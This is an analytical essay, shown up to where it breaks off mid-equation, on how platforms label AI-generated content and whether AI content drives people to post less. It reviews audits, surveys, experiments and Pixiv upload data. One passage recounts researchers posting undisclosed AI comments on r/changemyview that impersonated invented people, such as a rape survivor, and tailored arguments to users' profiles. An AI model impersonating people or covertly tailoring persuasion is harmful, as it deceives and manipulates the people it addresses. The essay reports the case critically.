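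According to Gao and colleagues, China was the only country with nationwide rules that required labels on AI-generated content of every kind, including text, in any public online space. The rules took effect in September 2025. AI tools must mark what they generate, users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms must check posts for it. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected if the platform has only found signs of AI. These grades are a sensible way to deal with uncertain evidence, although a "suspected" label on human writing could still harm its author.

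The version of California's law enacted in 2025 places duties on AI companies that are closer to those in the European law, but it does not cover text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users visible ones, and supply a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must also check for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and they may not knowingly remove the data. If platforms comply, fewer C2PA records should disappear after upload.

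### How many deepfakes get a label?

The upload test used fresh files with their marks in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied posts already in circulation, collecting 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 words connected with social and political risks, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform.

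They classed 75 of the 500 posts as deepfakes and found 43 of these through the risk words. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had an AI label. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 48%, so this evidence is too weak to rank the platforms. Among all the deepfakes in the sample with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count seems to include labels that creators set with the platform's own tool. On X and YouTube, the scraped data didn't distinguish creators' labels from those the platforms added themselves. In the full collection, creators had added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. The platforms may therefore have recognised fewer than 33% of the deepfakes by themselves.

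The researchers probably missed some deepfakes too, since they counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs. Five posts had an AI label even though the researchers saw no such signs or weren't sure. The true labelling rate is below 33% if the most convincing deepfakes are usually unlabelled, but it could be higher if platforms detect them through metadata.

The 33% and 61% figures measure different things. Every file in the upload test was AI-generated and came straight from the tool, usually with a machine-readable mark. A deepfake in a real feed may have first passed through an editing app, a screenshot and other platforms. Some of the gap is probably due to marks lost along the way, but the two samples also contain very different material.

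Earlier audits found labelling rates from zero to about half. In early 2024, before Meta introduced its labels, DiResta and Goldstein found no labels on 120 Facebook pages that posted many AI-generated images. A 2025 master's thesis by Kuipers at Delft University of Technology looked at videos with AI hashtags. The audits by Stanusch and colleagues covered search results and accounts devoted to AI content.

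| Date and platform | Posts checked | What counted as a label | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, TikTok | AI imagery in searches for ordinary hashtags | Labels and AI hashtags in captions | About half |
| June 2025, Instagram | The same, but only 13 posts | The same | 23% |
| August 2025, TikTok | Posts by accounts devoted to AI content | Labels and disclosures in captions | Under half |
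| 2025, YouTube Shorts | Videos with AI hashtags | Labels only | 52% |
| 2025, TikTok | Videos with AI hashtags | Labels only | 38% |
| August 2026, four platforms | Deepfakes found through risk words | Labels only | 33% |

The table's rows differ in how posts were chosen and what counted as a label, so the lower rates further down don't show that labelling got worse. Creators who write #madewithai in a caption have already disclosed the AI and are more likely to use the label as well. In the 2026 collection, 74% of Instagram posts from the AI searches had a label, compared with 19% from the risk searches, though the second group also contained far more human-made posts. Counting captions as labels raises the rate. Restricting the sample to deepfakes leaves out cartoons and other harmless images, whose creators may have less reason to hide how they made them.

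Some evidence suggests that labelling is improving. In the August 2025 audit, TikTok itself had labelled only about 1% of the posts, and creators had applied most of the other labels. By 2026, platforms were applying a larger share of the labels. Labels were also more common on newer posts, and labelling rose sharply on YouTube after it introduced its internal detector. However, more AI-generated uploads could produce the same rise without any improvement in detection.

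Upload tests are easier to compare, since the researchers know that every file is AI-generated. Earlier in 2026, the publication Indicator posted content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models and found that YouTube labelled about half of it, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. In the September test, YouTube labelled one of two files from the same three companies, TikTok three of five and Instagram all five. The September samples are tiny and the models may have changed, but Instagram's improvement is too large to dismiss. Instagram labelled neither of the two files from Kling, a Chinese generator, although both had AI metadata and a visible watermark.

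## The argument that automated content makes people stop taking part

Labels miss much of the AI-generated content in circulation, so people often have to guess whether a person wrote what they are reading. Several writers expect the guessing, or the sheer volume of AI content, to drive people out of public conversation. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Much of what people see on social media is AI-generated.
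2. People notice this, or at least suspect it.
3. They respond less to posts that they suspect.
4. Human posters get less attention, or trust their audience less, and so post less.
5. They move to small private communities.

Hardly anyone states all five premises. The designer Maggie Appleton published an early version of the argument in her essay *The Dark Forest and Generative AI* in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. She built on a 2019 comparison by Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter, who likened the public web to a forest at night that seems lifeless because the animals are hiding from predators. On the web, people are hiding from bots, advertisers and trolls. Appleton predicted that language models would make this worse. Marketers would set up software to publish endless motivational posts on LinkedIn (premise 1), and people would become "deeply sceptical of one another's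 realness" (premise 2). Those who wanted relaxed conversation already had to hide in places like invitation-only Slack channels and Discord groups (premise 5). She didn't say outright that readers would reply less or that people would post less, but the retreat she described is hard to explain unless something like that happens.

In a talk based on the essay, Appleton (2023) said people retreat because publishing now costs almost nothing and wading through the results takes readers too much time and energy. She also expected people to assume everyone online is a model until proven human. Yet much of the essay advises people on how to prove in public that they are human, for example by using new slang or local detail that a model wouldn't know. Premise 4 leaves out people who follow this advice and respond to suspicion by writing more distinctively.

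In *As social networks fill up with AI slop*, Ben Werdmuller concludes from Pangram's LinkedIn figures that falling trust is driving people to group chats. The figures support only premise 1. Most of the doubt is about the steps between that premise and the conclusion.

### Lost attention and lost trust

The argument combines two routes to withdrawal, and only one of them needs anybody to suspect anything.

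On the first route, people stop posting because their posts get less attention. Viewers have limited time, and AI-generated posts take up some of the space in their feeds. For example, someone who used to get 40 likes for a photograph of her garden now gets 15, concludes that nobody is interested, and stops posting. This can happen even if neither she nor her followers know that AI exists, so this route doesn't depend on premises 2 and 3. James O'Sullivan makes this kind of claim in *The Last Days Of Social Media*. Slashdot's *What Happens After the Death of Social Media?* quotes him saying that human posts are "receiving fewer interactions" than slop and other content built for clicks.

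A large influx of new human posters would have the same effect, since AI matters here only as an easy source of competing posts. The effect also depends on the ranking system. If a feed shows most AI-generated posts to almost nobody, as the Chinese video platform's did, human posters may lose very little.

On the second route, people stop taking part because they lose trust. A reader leaves a moving story unanswered because a chatbot may have invented it. A poster doubts that the replies come from people, or worries that readers will think a machine wrote her posts. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier relays an extreme version of this idea, in which AI content becomes so easy to produce and so hard to detect that disbelief is the only rational response to anything online.

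On this route, whether people leave depends on what they believe about the share of AI-generated posts. Users could leave a feed where the share is 5% because they think it is 60%, so people could leave a platform because of AI even if Premise 1 is false there. Users who never wonder about the share could stay even if it is 60%.

Reliably labelling AI-generated posts might restore trust in unlabelled ones, but it wouldn't make more room in the feed for human posts. Ranking AI-generated posts lower would make room, though it might do little for readers who still can't tell which of the remaining posts are human.

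The routes can also combine. If readers wrongly suspect that a person's post is AI-generated and scroll past it, the author loses attention.

### The market for lemons

In *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*, Lars Doucet bases the argument about trust on Akerlof's (1970) economics paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Akerlof asked what happens when sellers of used cars know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't.

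In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars sell.

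Doucet's clearest parallel is the telephone. In the early 1990s he answered every call, because about 90% came from somebody his family knew. People have to spend time answering a call before they find out what it is. As spam increased, they stopped answering unknown numbers, so honest strangers couldn't reach them either. By the same reasoning, readers who can't tell human posts from machine posts give them all the low level of attention that the average post deserves. People who put real effort into their posts get too little back and leave, which makes the average worse. The designer Frank Chimero likes the lemons model because it explains how the result can be bad for everyone even when everyone acts reasonably.

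The comparison breaks down in several places, and not all of them weaken the argument.

- Akerlof's buyers can't tell one car from another, but readers often know who is posting. A friend's holiday photographs don't have to share the reputation of the average post. Doucet makes a related point about cars, which an owner can always sell privately to a friend who trusts him. The social media equivalent is a group chat.
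- A bad car costs its buyer a lot of money. A bad post costs a few seconds, and the reader can stop after one line.
- A lemon is bad by definition, whereas an AI-generated post may be useful and a human one may be rubbish. The model fits best for readers who object to AI content however good it is.
- The stock of cars in the model is fixed. Anyone can make more AI-generated posts for almost nothing, so the share of lemons can rise much faster than it could in a car market.

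Akerlof distinguished his lemons model from Gresham's law, under which bad money drives out good. Under Gresham's law, both sides can presumably tell the coins apart, but the coins exchange at the same rate. The loss of attention to human posts looks more like Gresham's law than the lemons model. Readers may recognise slop and still see fewer human posts, because the ranking formula gives a predicted reaction the same weight whoever made the post.

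### When does posting stop being worth it?

The numbers in this example are invented. A person expects ten replies to a post. A human reply is worth 1 to her, an automated reply is worth nothing, and writing the post costs her 6 in time and effort. If a fraction *b* of the replies is automated, the post is worth

10 × (1 − *b*) − 6

With no automated replies, she gains 4. If 30% are automated, she still gains 1, so she posts. At 50% she loses 1, so she doesn't. The break-even point is 40%. (Economists use the same kind of rule for people who sell their work. In the model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a creator may leave a platform if her sales don't cover her cost of taking part.)

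The example assumes that automated replies replace human ones. If she instead gets ten human replies and ten automated ones, half are automated but she still gains 4. Extra automated replies harm her only if she has to sort through them. If dismissing each one reduces her gain by 0.5, the ten together reduce it by 5, and posting leaves her worse off by 1.

The formula covers both routes. On the trust route, *b* is her guess about the replies, which may be far too high. On the attention route, she gets five replies instead of ten, though all of them may be human.

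One person's decision to stop posting affects everyone else's. Suppose a feed has 60 human posts and 40 AI-generated ones, an AI share of 40%. If 20 of the human posts disappear, the feed has 40 of each and the AI share rises to 50%, although nobody has added any AI content.

To see whether the loop continues, suppose that each post comes from a different account, which also leaves ten replies spread evenly over all the posts. Automated accounts publish the AI-generated posts. Each post then gets ten replies, and the automated fraction equals the AI share. Suppose also that posting costs 6.5 for 20 of the people, 5.5 for another 20, and 3 for the rest.

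| Human posts | AI posts | AI share | Human replies per post | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40% | 6.0 | The 20 people with a cost of 6.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 5.0 | The 20 people with a cost of 5.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 67% | 3.3 | Nobody |

The loop stops after two-thirds of the people have left, because the rest find posting easy. If the effort of posting had been 3 for all of the last 40 people, the loop would have stopped after one step. How far it runs depends on how many people are close to giving up, which is very hard to observe from outside.

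The argument also depends on whether people who stop posting stop replying too. If the first 20 stop posting but keep replying, the 600 human replies are spread over 80 posts instead of 100. Each post then gets 7.5 human replies, more than before, and even those 20 would gain from posting again. A rising AI share is therefore not enough to keep the loop going, because human replies also have to fall faster than posts.

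The assumption about replies is also too pessimistic for a site like Reddit, where people write nearly all of them.

### What would count against each premise

**Premise 1** would be false for a platform where AI-generated posts made up a small share of what people saw, even if they were a large share of what people published. Cui's figures support the premise much more strongly for LinkedIn than for Reddit.

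**Premise 2** would be false if most users rarely wondered whether a post was AI-generated. Showing that people are bad at telling the difference wouldn't disprove it, because people can suspect a post and be wrong. The 404 Media reporter who covered Pangram's figures has described the mental strain of constantly judging what is AI, but he writes about AI slop for a living and may notice it far more than most people do.

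The best test of premise 3 is an experiment that shows people the same post with and without an AI label. If they replied equally often to both, that would be strong evidence against the premise. Equal engagement in ordinary platform data is much weaker evidence, since readers may not have suspected that AI was involved. Doucet says he could also be wrong in a related way, if AI turns out to be a perfect substitute for human contact, in which case suspicion would hardly matter.

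**Premise 4** would look doubtful if the number of people posting held steady where the share of AI content rose, or fell just as much on platforms with little AI content. The test must count people rather than posts. People who write only because AI tools help them could also outnumber those who leave.

**Premise 5** has two parts, and either can be false on its own. People who stop posting might just watch without joining a private community, or they might join one for reasons unrelated to AI. Those who do move may write as much as before, so a fall in public posts doesn't show that people have stopped talking to each other.

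### Other reasons to post less

Even if people are posting less in public, AI content isn't the only possible cause. ThePrint quotes the New Yorker writer Kyle Chayka on "Posting Zero", a point at which ordinary people stop sharing because they tire of "the noise, the friction, and the exposure". AI slop adds to the noise, but exposure was a problem before AI slop appeared.

Short video is one rival explanation for the decline in posting. Apps built around it offer an endless supply of clips by strangers, and making a watchable clip takes more effort than writing a sentence. People may have switched from posting to watching without ever suspecting a bot. If so, posting should have started to fall when feeds turned to video, which on many platforms happened before ChatGPT was released.

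People may also fear that an old post will come back to harm them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 49% of adults surveyed worried about their posts causing them problems in future. The figure was 43% a year earlier, but the survey method changed, so the trend is only indicative. In related interviews, some people preferred posts that expire, such as Instagram Stories. This fear could also lead people to move to private groups, which makes it harder to attribute that move to AI content. Appleton gives a version of this explanation in her talk, saying that many people avoid the public web because a mob might turn on them. Her example is a woman who drew hostile replies by tweeting about morning coffee in the garden with her husband.

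Venkatesh Rao's *Dead Forest Theory*, published in the AI-assisted section of his newsletter, attributes the retreat mainly to these older causes. Rao, who coined the term "cozyweb" for the private spaces people retreat to, says the retreat began well before language models, which in his view "merely paved the dead cowpaths". He thinks AI plays a smaller part by reducing the incentive to write anything new in public. According to *Against the Dark Forest*, the anxiety was already widespread by the end of the 2010s among people whose living depended on their online persona. Those people write many of the essays about leaving, and casual users may feel differently.

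The alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from this argument is that chatbots have replaced forums. Someone who once asked strangers why her tomato plants were turning yellow can now ask ChatGPT. AI would then have caused the drop in posts, but AI-generated content on the forum would not. Both effects would begin in late 2022, so timing alone isn't enough to tell them apart, but the type of post that declines might be. If chatbots are the reason, factual questions should decline first, even on forums that keep AI-generated posts out, while personal stories and jokes should decline less.

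## Do people respond less to posts they take to be AI-made?

People respond somewhat less to a post when a label says that AI made it. On TikTok, labeled posts got about 7% to 8% fewer likes. Without a label, readers often don't notice AI in a written post, so they have no reason to treat it differently. The evidence for premise 3 is therefore fairly good when people know a post is AI-made, but premise 2 is weaker than it appears from surveys.

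### How many people suspect AI?

In April 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,557 US adults for Pangram. According to Pangram's *67% of People Consuming Online Content Are Spotting Misleading Info from AI* (2026), 71% of those who use online content believed they saw AI-generated posts or articles at least several times a week, and 41% said daily. When asked about content they thought was AI-generated, 61% said they were unlikely to read or engage with it, and 31% said they were likely to.

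Pangram, which sells an AI detector, paid for the poll. The poll also found that 75% of online users were interested in a tool that flags AI content. YouGov did the fieldwork and weighted the sample, so the figures are probably a fair record of what people answered. The bigger problem is that asking about AI content prompts people to think about it. Someone who says they see it daily may otherwise think about it only when they see an obvious example, such as a hand with six fingers.

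*How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a page by the public relations agency Sherlock Communications, cites two 2025 surveys from organisations that don't sell detectors. The research company Ipsos found that 79% of people across 30 countries wanted companies to disclose their use of AI. Pew Research Center found that 76% of US adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell AI content from human content, but only 12% felt extremely or very confident that they could. In Pangram's poll, 56% believed they could tell the difference. Much of the gap between 12% and 56% may come from the wording, since people can believe they can tell the difference without being very confident.

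These answers are consistent with a general suspicion that the feed contains some AI-made posts. Premise 3 requires readers to suspect particular posts, because they can't hold back a reply to a post for seeming AI-made unless they suspect that post.

### What readers notice without a label

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested this with six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. They had two models rewrite each post with four prompts, which gave 48 AI-assisted versions. Before any mention of AI, 214 LinkedIn users each rated one original and three rewritten posts for trustworthiness and transparency. They then saw the same posts again and judged whether a person had written each one without AI.

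Readers were right about whether a person had written a post 49% of the time, which is about chance, and when unsure they tended to assume that a person had. The rewriting had no detectable effect on trust. Joos and colleagues had expected readers to trust the rewritten posts more because the prose would be clearer, and they attribute the null result to readers not noticing the rewriting.

More detailed prompts produced posts that readers trusted more but also recognised more easily as AI-made. One prompt told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post, and readers found those versions more trustworthy, even though the author had never checked the added idea.

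The experiment doesn't cover posts that a model wrote from scratch, and it measured trust, not replies. A reader who sees the same chatbot phrasing in twenty posts in a row might also notice a pattern that isn't visible in four. Still, the tendency to assume a human author counts against premise 2. If LinkedIn users had become deeply suspicious, they should have assumed a post was AI-made when they were unsure.

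People can also trust an author less if they wrongly suspect the author of using AI. In a 2019 experiment that Joos and colleagues describe, Jakesch and others showed people Airbnb profiles that hosts had written themselves. Readers trusted the hosts less if a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant. But a larger 2024 experiment by Li and Yang found that AI labels had no significant effect on the credibility of text.

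### AI tools in a live discussion

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) studied 680 Americans talking to each other on a forum much like Reddit, which is very different from rating posts one at a time. The researchers put them into groups of five and gave each group either no AI or one of four tools that ran on GPT-4o. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: whether cats or dogs are better, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

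| Tool | What it did | Differences from the groups without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answered questions in a sidebar | Longer comments, which others found less informative; lower ratings for replies |
| Conversation starter | Suggested ways into the discussion | Longer comments, more replies and more even participation; lower ratings for comments and replies |
| Feedback | Advised on a draft before the user posted it | Longer comments; lower ratings for replies |
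| Suggestions | Offered replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral | Longer comments and more "love" reactions; slightly higher ratings for replies, on weak evidence |

All four tools increased the number of dislikes. Volume rose substantially in the chat groups, where contributions averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI. People who had the chat or suggestions tool also became more convinced that AI could get them to join online discussions.

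Participants then said which members of their group they thought had used AI. In the groups without a tool, they suspected 13.8% of the others, but the rules banned outside AI, so most of these suspicions were probably wrong. The figure was 38% to 44% in the groups with a tool, where participants could guess that the others had it too, without detecting AI in any comment. Only 13% to 16% of comments in the chat groups shared text directly with the model's answers.

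People kept replying despite the suspicion and the dislikes. Comments were more likely to get a reply in the conversation starter groups, and none of the other tools clearly reduced the chance of one. This is only weak evidence against premise 3, because the participants were strangers whom the researchers had paid to discuss a topic for ten minutes, with nothing else to read. On a real platform, people can scroll past a comment they find generic.

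Møller and colleagues also report that once someone had used AI in a thread, the quality of the later conversation fell, even among people who weren't using the tools. If this spillover also occurs on real platforms, AI-generated comments could make human ones worse without anyone recognising them as AI. But participants chose whether to use the tools, and those who ignored them may have been less interested in the discussion from the start, which makes the spillover hard to isolate.

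### What a label does to engagement

When a post is labeled as AI-generated, people don't have to guess whether it is. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. The 2026 version covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and includes eight experiments. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a newsletter summary, reports drops of 7% to 8% in likes and 7% in comments and shares combined.

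The TikTok data alone can't prove that the label caused the drop, because a creator who started labeling videos may also have started making different ones. The experiments deal with this by changing the disclosure while keeping the quality of the post the same.

Carney and colleagues attribute the drop to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had put in less effort. They found that it did not come from doubts about quality, wariness of artificial content or a general dislike of AI. Science Says reports that people credited creators with 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The drop disappeared when the AI tool seemed to take work to use, as with Photoshop's neural filters.

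Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found much larger drops. In two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants, they showed people Instagram profiles with images labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' university, reports how far emotional engagement fell compared with the human-created label:

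| Type of content | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Informational, such as a product explanation | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

The participants also became less willing to like or share the posts. If people saw an emotional post first and learned from a label afterwards that AI had enhanced it, the penalty shrank by about 13 points. A late label didn't shrink the penalty for fully AI-generated posts.

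Drops of 27 to 46 points are compatible with a 7% fall in likes. The larger figures describe how people said they felt about a post, while a like is something they did. People in an experiment also have little to look at besides the post and its label, whereas many people scrolling through a feed never notice the label. To use made-up numbers, if a label reduced likes by 30% among people who noticed it, and a quarter of viewers did, total likes would fall by only 7.5%. Wessel cites figures from Meta in which only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. More people must have seen a label than tapped on it, but the figure doesn't suggest much interest.

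In Pangram's poll, 61% of people said they were unlikely to engage with AI content, but engagement on TikTok did not fall by anything close to 61% when labels arrived. Some people who hold this view probably missed the labels, and others may have liked the video anyway.

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large field experiment on computer-generated influencers, with more than 1.8 million consumers. The experiment used random assignment and measured real behaviour. Disclosing that the influencer was AI reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched the video for three seconds. This is good evidence that disclosure changes what people do, although clicking on a link in influencer marketing is very different from answering a friend's post.

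### Studies that found no drop

Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content in their June 2025 TikTok searches. They also found that AI content was shared more than other content, with or without a label. Their sample was far too small to detect a 7% effect, so the result is compatible with the larger TikTok study. It contained about 140 different AI videos, roughly half of them labelled. If likes commonly vary sevenfold between videos, chance alone could give one group nearly twice the typical likes of the other. Creators, rather than TikTok, had applied nearly all of the labels.

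Several experiments have also found little or no effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews some of them. Gamage and others tested ten label designs and found that a label didn't significantly change how much people said they would engage. Wittenberg and others tested misleading posts and found that labels about a post's AI origin had little effect on intentions to engage, while warnings that a post might mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing it. If people respond less to AI-made posts because they feel a weaker bond with the creator, the AI labels may have had little effect in that study because people have little bond to lose with an unfamiliar account that posts a fake news picture.

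In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but did not change engagement. This can help a platform decide how much detail to put in a label, but it doesn't show whether having a label reduces engagement compared with having none.

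However, Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos, with nearly 500 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI could raise engagement while lowering perceived quality. Curiosity might explain the higher engagement, and if so, the effect should fade as labels become common.

Engagement is also only one kind of response. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which the labels did not make messages less persuasive. A reader can apparently decline to like a message and still be persuaded by it.

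Taken together, the studies indicate that people respond somewhat less to posts from individual creators when the posts are disclosed as AI-made, especially if the content is personal or emotional. The evidence for this effect is weaker for factual posts and posts from strangers. Most of the experiments used questions about likes, shares or general willingness to engage, and very few counted written replies, which matter most for the argument about participation.

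### Why AI can help a post and an AI label can hurt it

Wu and colleagues found that an author's more AI-like LinkedIn posts got slightly more engagement than their other posts. This doesn't conflict with the label studies, because most of these readers saw no label. Whatever its cause, the advantage lasts as long as readers don't know a post is AI-made.

A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a handwritten post would get 100 reactions. With AI help it gets 110 if nobody suspects AI and 80 if everyone knows. If a fraction *k* of readers know or suspect, it gets

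110 − 30*k*

AI help would increase reactions to a post as long as fewer than a third of readers realized it had been used. If a post written without AI gets 100 reactions, an unlabelled post written with AI help would get 107 when 10% of readers suspect it. If the author labelled the post and half the readers noticed, it would get 95, fewer than if the author had not used AI.

The same calculation comes out worse for someone who doesn't use AI but sounds as if they do. If readers who suspect AI react 30 points less whether or not they are right, and 10% suspect a handwritten post, it gets 97 reactions instead of 100, and its author has no gain from AI to offset the loss.

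Rijsbosch and colleagues note that lower engagement on labelled content could discourage people from disclosing AI use. LeeYouk interviewed a creator who made finance posts for an Instagram magazine linked to a Korean broadcaster and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. The creator hadn't disclosed this, partly because the edits seemed minor and partly for fear that viewers would think the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. The results from Seeger and colleagues suggest that this fear is reasonable, but also that an "AI-enhanced" label would reduce engagement about half as much as an "AI-generated" one.

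Disclosing AI use can damage the author's reputation as well as the post's reach. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was compulsory.

Voluntary labels will therefore tend to come from creators with little to lose, such as accounts whose followers come for AI videos. Creators who sell a personal story have the most reason not to disclose AI use. Automatic platform labels would take the choice away from creators, but platforms also lose engagement if the labels work. Wessel thinks many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook for that reason.

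A less evasive option is for creators to say what they did themselves and what the tool did, since the penalty depends partly on perceived effort. This could help honest creators for as long as viewers believe such statements, but they are easy to fake. Someone can claim twenty minutes of careful work on a picture that took ten seconds.

### What happens to posts without a label

Labelling some posts as AI-generated may also lead viewers to conclude that the unlabelled ones are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw twelve mostly political posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. A third saw no labels, and the rest saw labels on three of the six AI images. Everyone said whether they thought the events in the pictures had really happened.

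On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09, and labels saying "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost the same effect. Seeing labels on some images also raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth of the size of that drop. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, which is a benefit because the events they showed did happen. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could have been due to chance.

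These figures give a rough idea of how many AI images a platform needs to label before labels do more good than harm. Suppose, pessimistically, that unlabelled AI images gain the full 0.019. If a platform labels a share *L* of its AI images, average belief in AI images changes by

−0.091*L* + 0.019(1 − *L*)

The change in average belief is negative once *L* passes 17%. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, about a third of the deepfakes had labels. At that rate, labels would reduce average belief by about 0.017, a small net benefit. But the average counts all images equally, and one convincing unlabelled fake could do more harm than labels on dozens of others prevent. The size of the spillover may also depend on how many labels people see.

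Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a related problem in a survey experiment with 1,354 participants. They paired true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims shown with them, as intended. It also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with AI images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only describes the image's origin.

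The spillover is mildly encouraging for participation. If labels make real photographs more believable, they may reduce the general suspicion described in premise 2. Neither experiment measured whether people replied more to the unlabelled posts.

### Known and unknown bots on Reddit

Two Reddit experiments tested how people respond to machines in real communities. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) used one account that looked human and another that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Between April 2025 and January 2026, the accounts gave fairly inexperienced users small awards with a short message that either praised their logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that their post had won a lottery. A control group got nothing. The study covered 2,442 cases across nine conditions.

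Recipients were much more likely to reply privately to the apparent human than to the bot, which supports premise 3 for accounts that people know are automated. But they also replied to the human less often when the message was about a lottery than when it praised their logic or integrity. As in the TikTok research, people seem to respond to signs that somebody paid attention to them, and a bot gives few such signs.

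The awards didn't make people more active on Reddit over the next 12 hours. Users who won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions than the control group (*p* = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (*p* = 0.009), but this is weak evidence that bots put people off posting. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected values. With eight kinds of award compared with the control group, the standard correction requires a *p*-value below about 0.006 for the strongest result, and neither result meets that threshold. The bots also sent fixed messages, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a chatbot that holds a conversation.

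Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something much closer to that on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, ending in early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments there without telling anyone. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For others, a model guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from their posting history, then tailored the argument to them.

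Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the human average includes hasty comments of a line or two. Still, many users took the AI comments seriously and answered them, despite any suspicion they had of AI in general.

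The reaction changed when the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They said that members came to the forum to talk to people and had never agreed to take part in research, and they complained to the university. Many users were furious, especially about the invented trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

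The users had good reasons to be angry that had little to do with AI. A human researcher who posed as a rape survivor to win arguments would also have caused outrage, so this case can't separate the reaction to AI from the reaction to the deception. The angry comments also don't show whether anyone stopped posting.

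## Do people post less where AI content spreads?

The best evidence that people post less where AI content spreads comes from artists. Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese art platform, uploaded about 10% less after an image generator brought a surge of AI pictures to the site. This supports premise 4, that human posters who lose attention or trust post less, but mainly for people who post a lot. The general public also reports posting less in surveys, but the results don't link the decline to AI-generated content.

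A fall in posting after AI content arrives doesn't show that AI caused it. People also post less during exams, after a platform redesigns its feed or when a craze passes. To rule these causes out, researchers need a comparison group of similar people whom AI affected much less.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv has more than 100 million registered users, who post illustrations and comics in the style of Japanese animation. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI, a writing service, released an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. In November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The generator drew a character slightly differently each time, which was a problem for comics, where readers expect the same hair and clothes in every panel, but not for single pictures.

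Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this gap to estimate the generator's effect on human artists. They compared about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in comic artists' uploads from the change in illustrators' uploads over the same months, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday or a new site design, cancels out.

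Suppose illustrators' uploads fell from 100 to 81 while comic artists' uploads fell from 100 to 90. If illustrators had followed the same trend as comic artists, they would have uploaded 90 works. They uploaded 81, which is 10% fewer.

The real calculation does this for every creator and month at once:

log(expected uploads) = creator + series and month + β × illustrator × after launch

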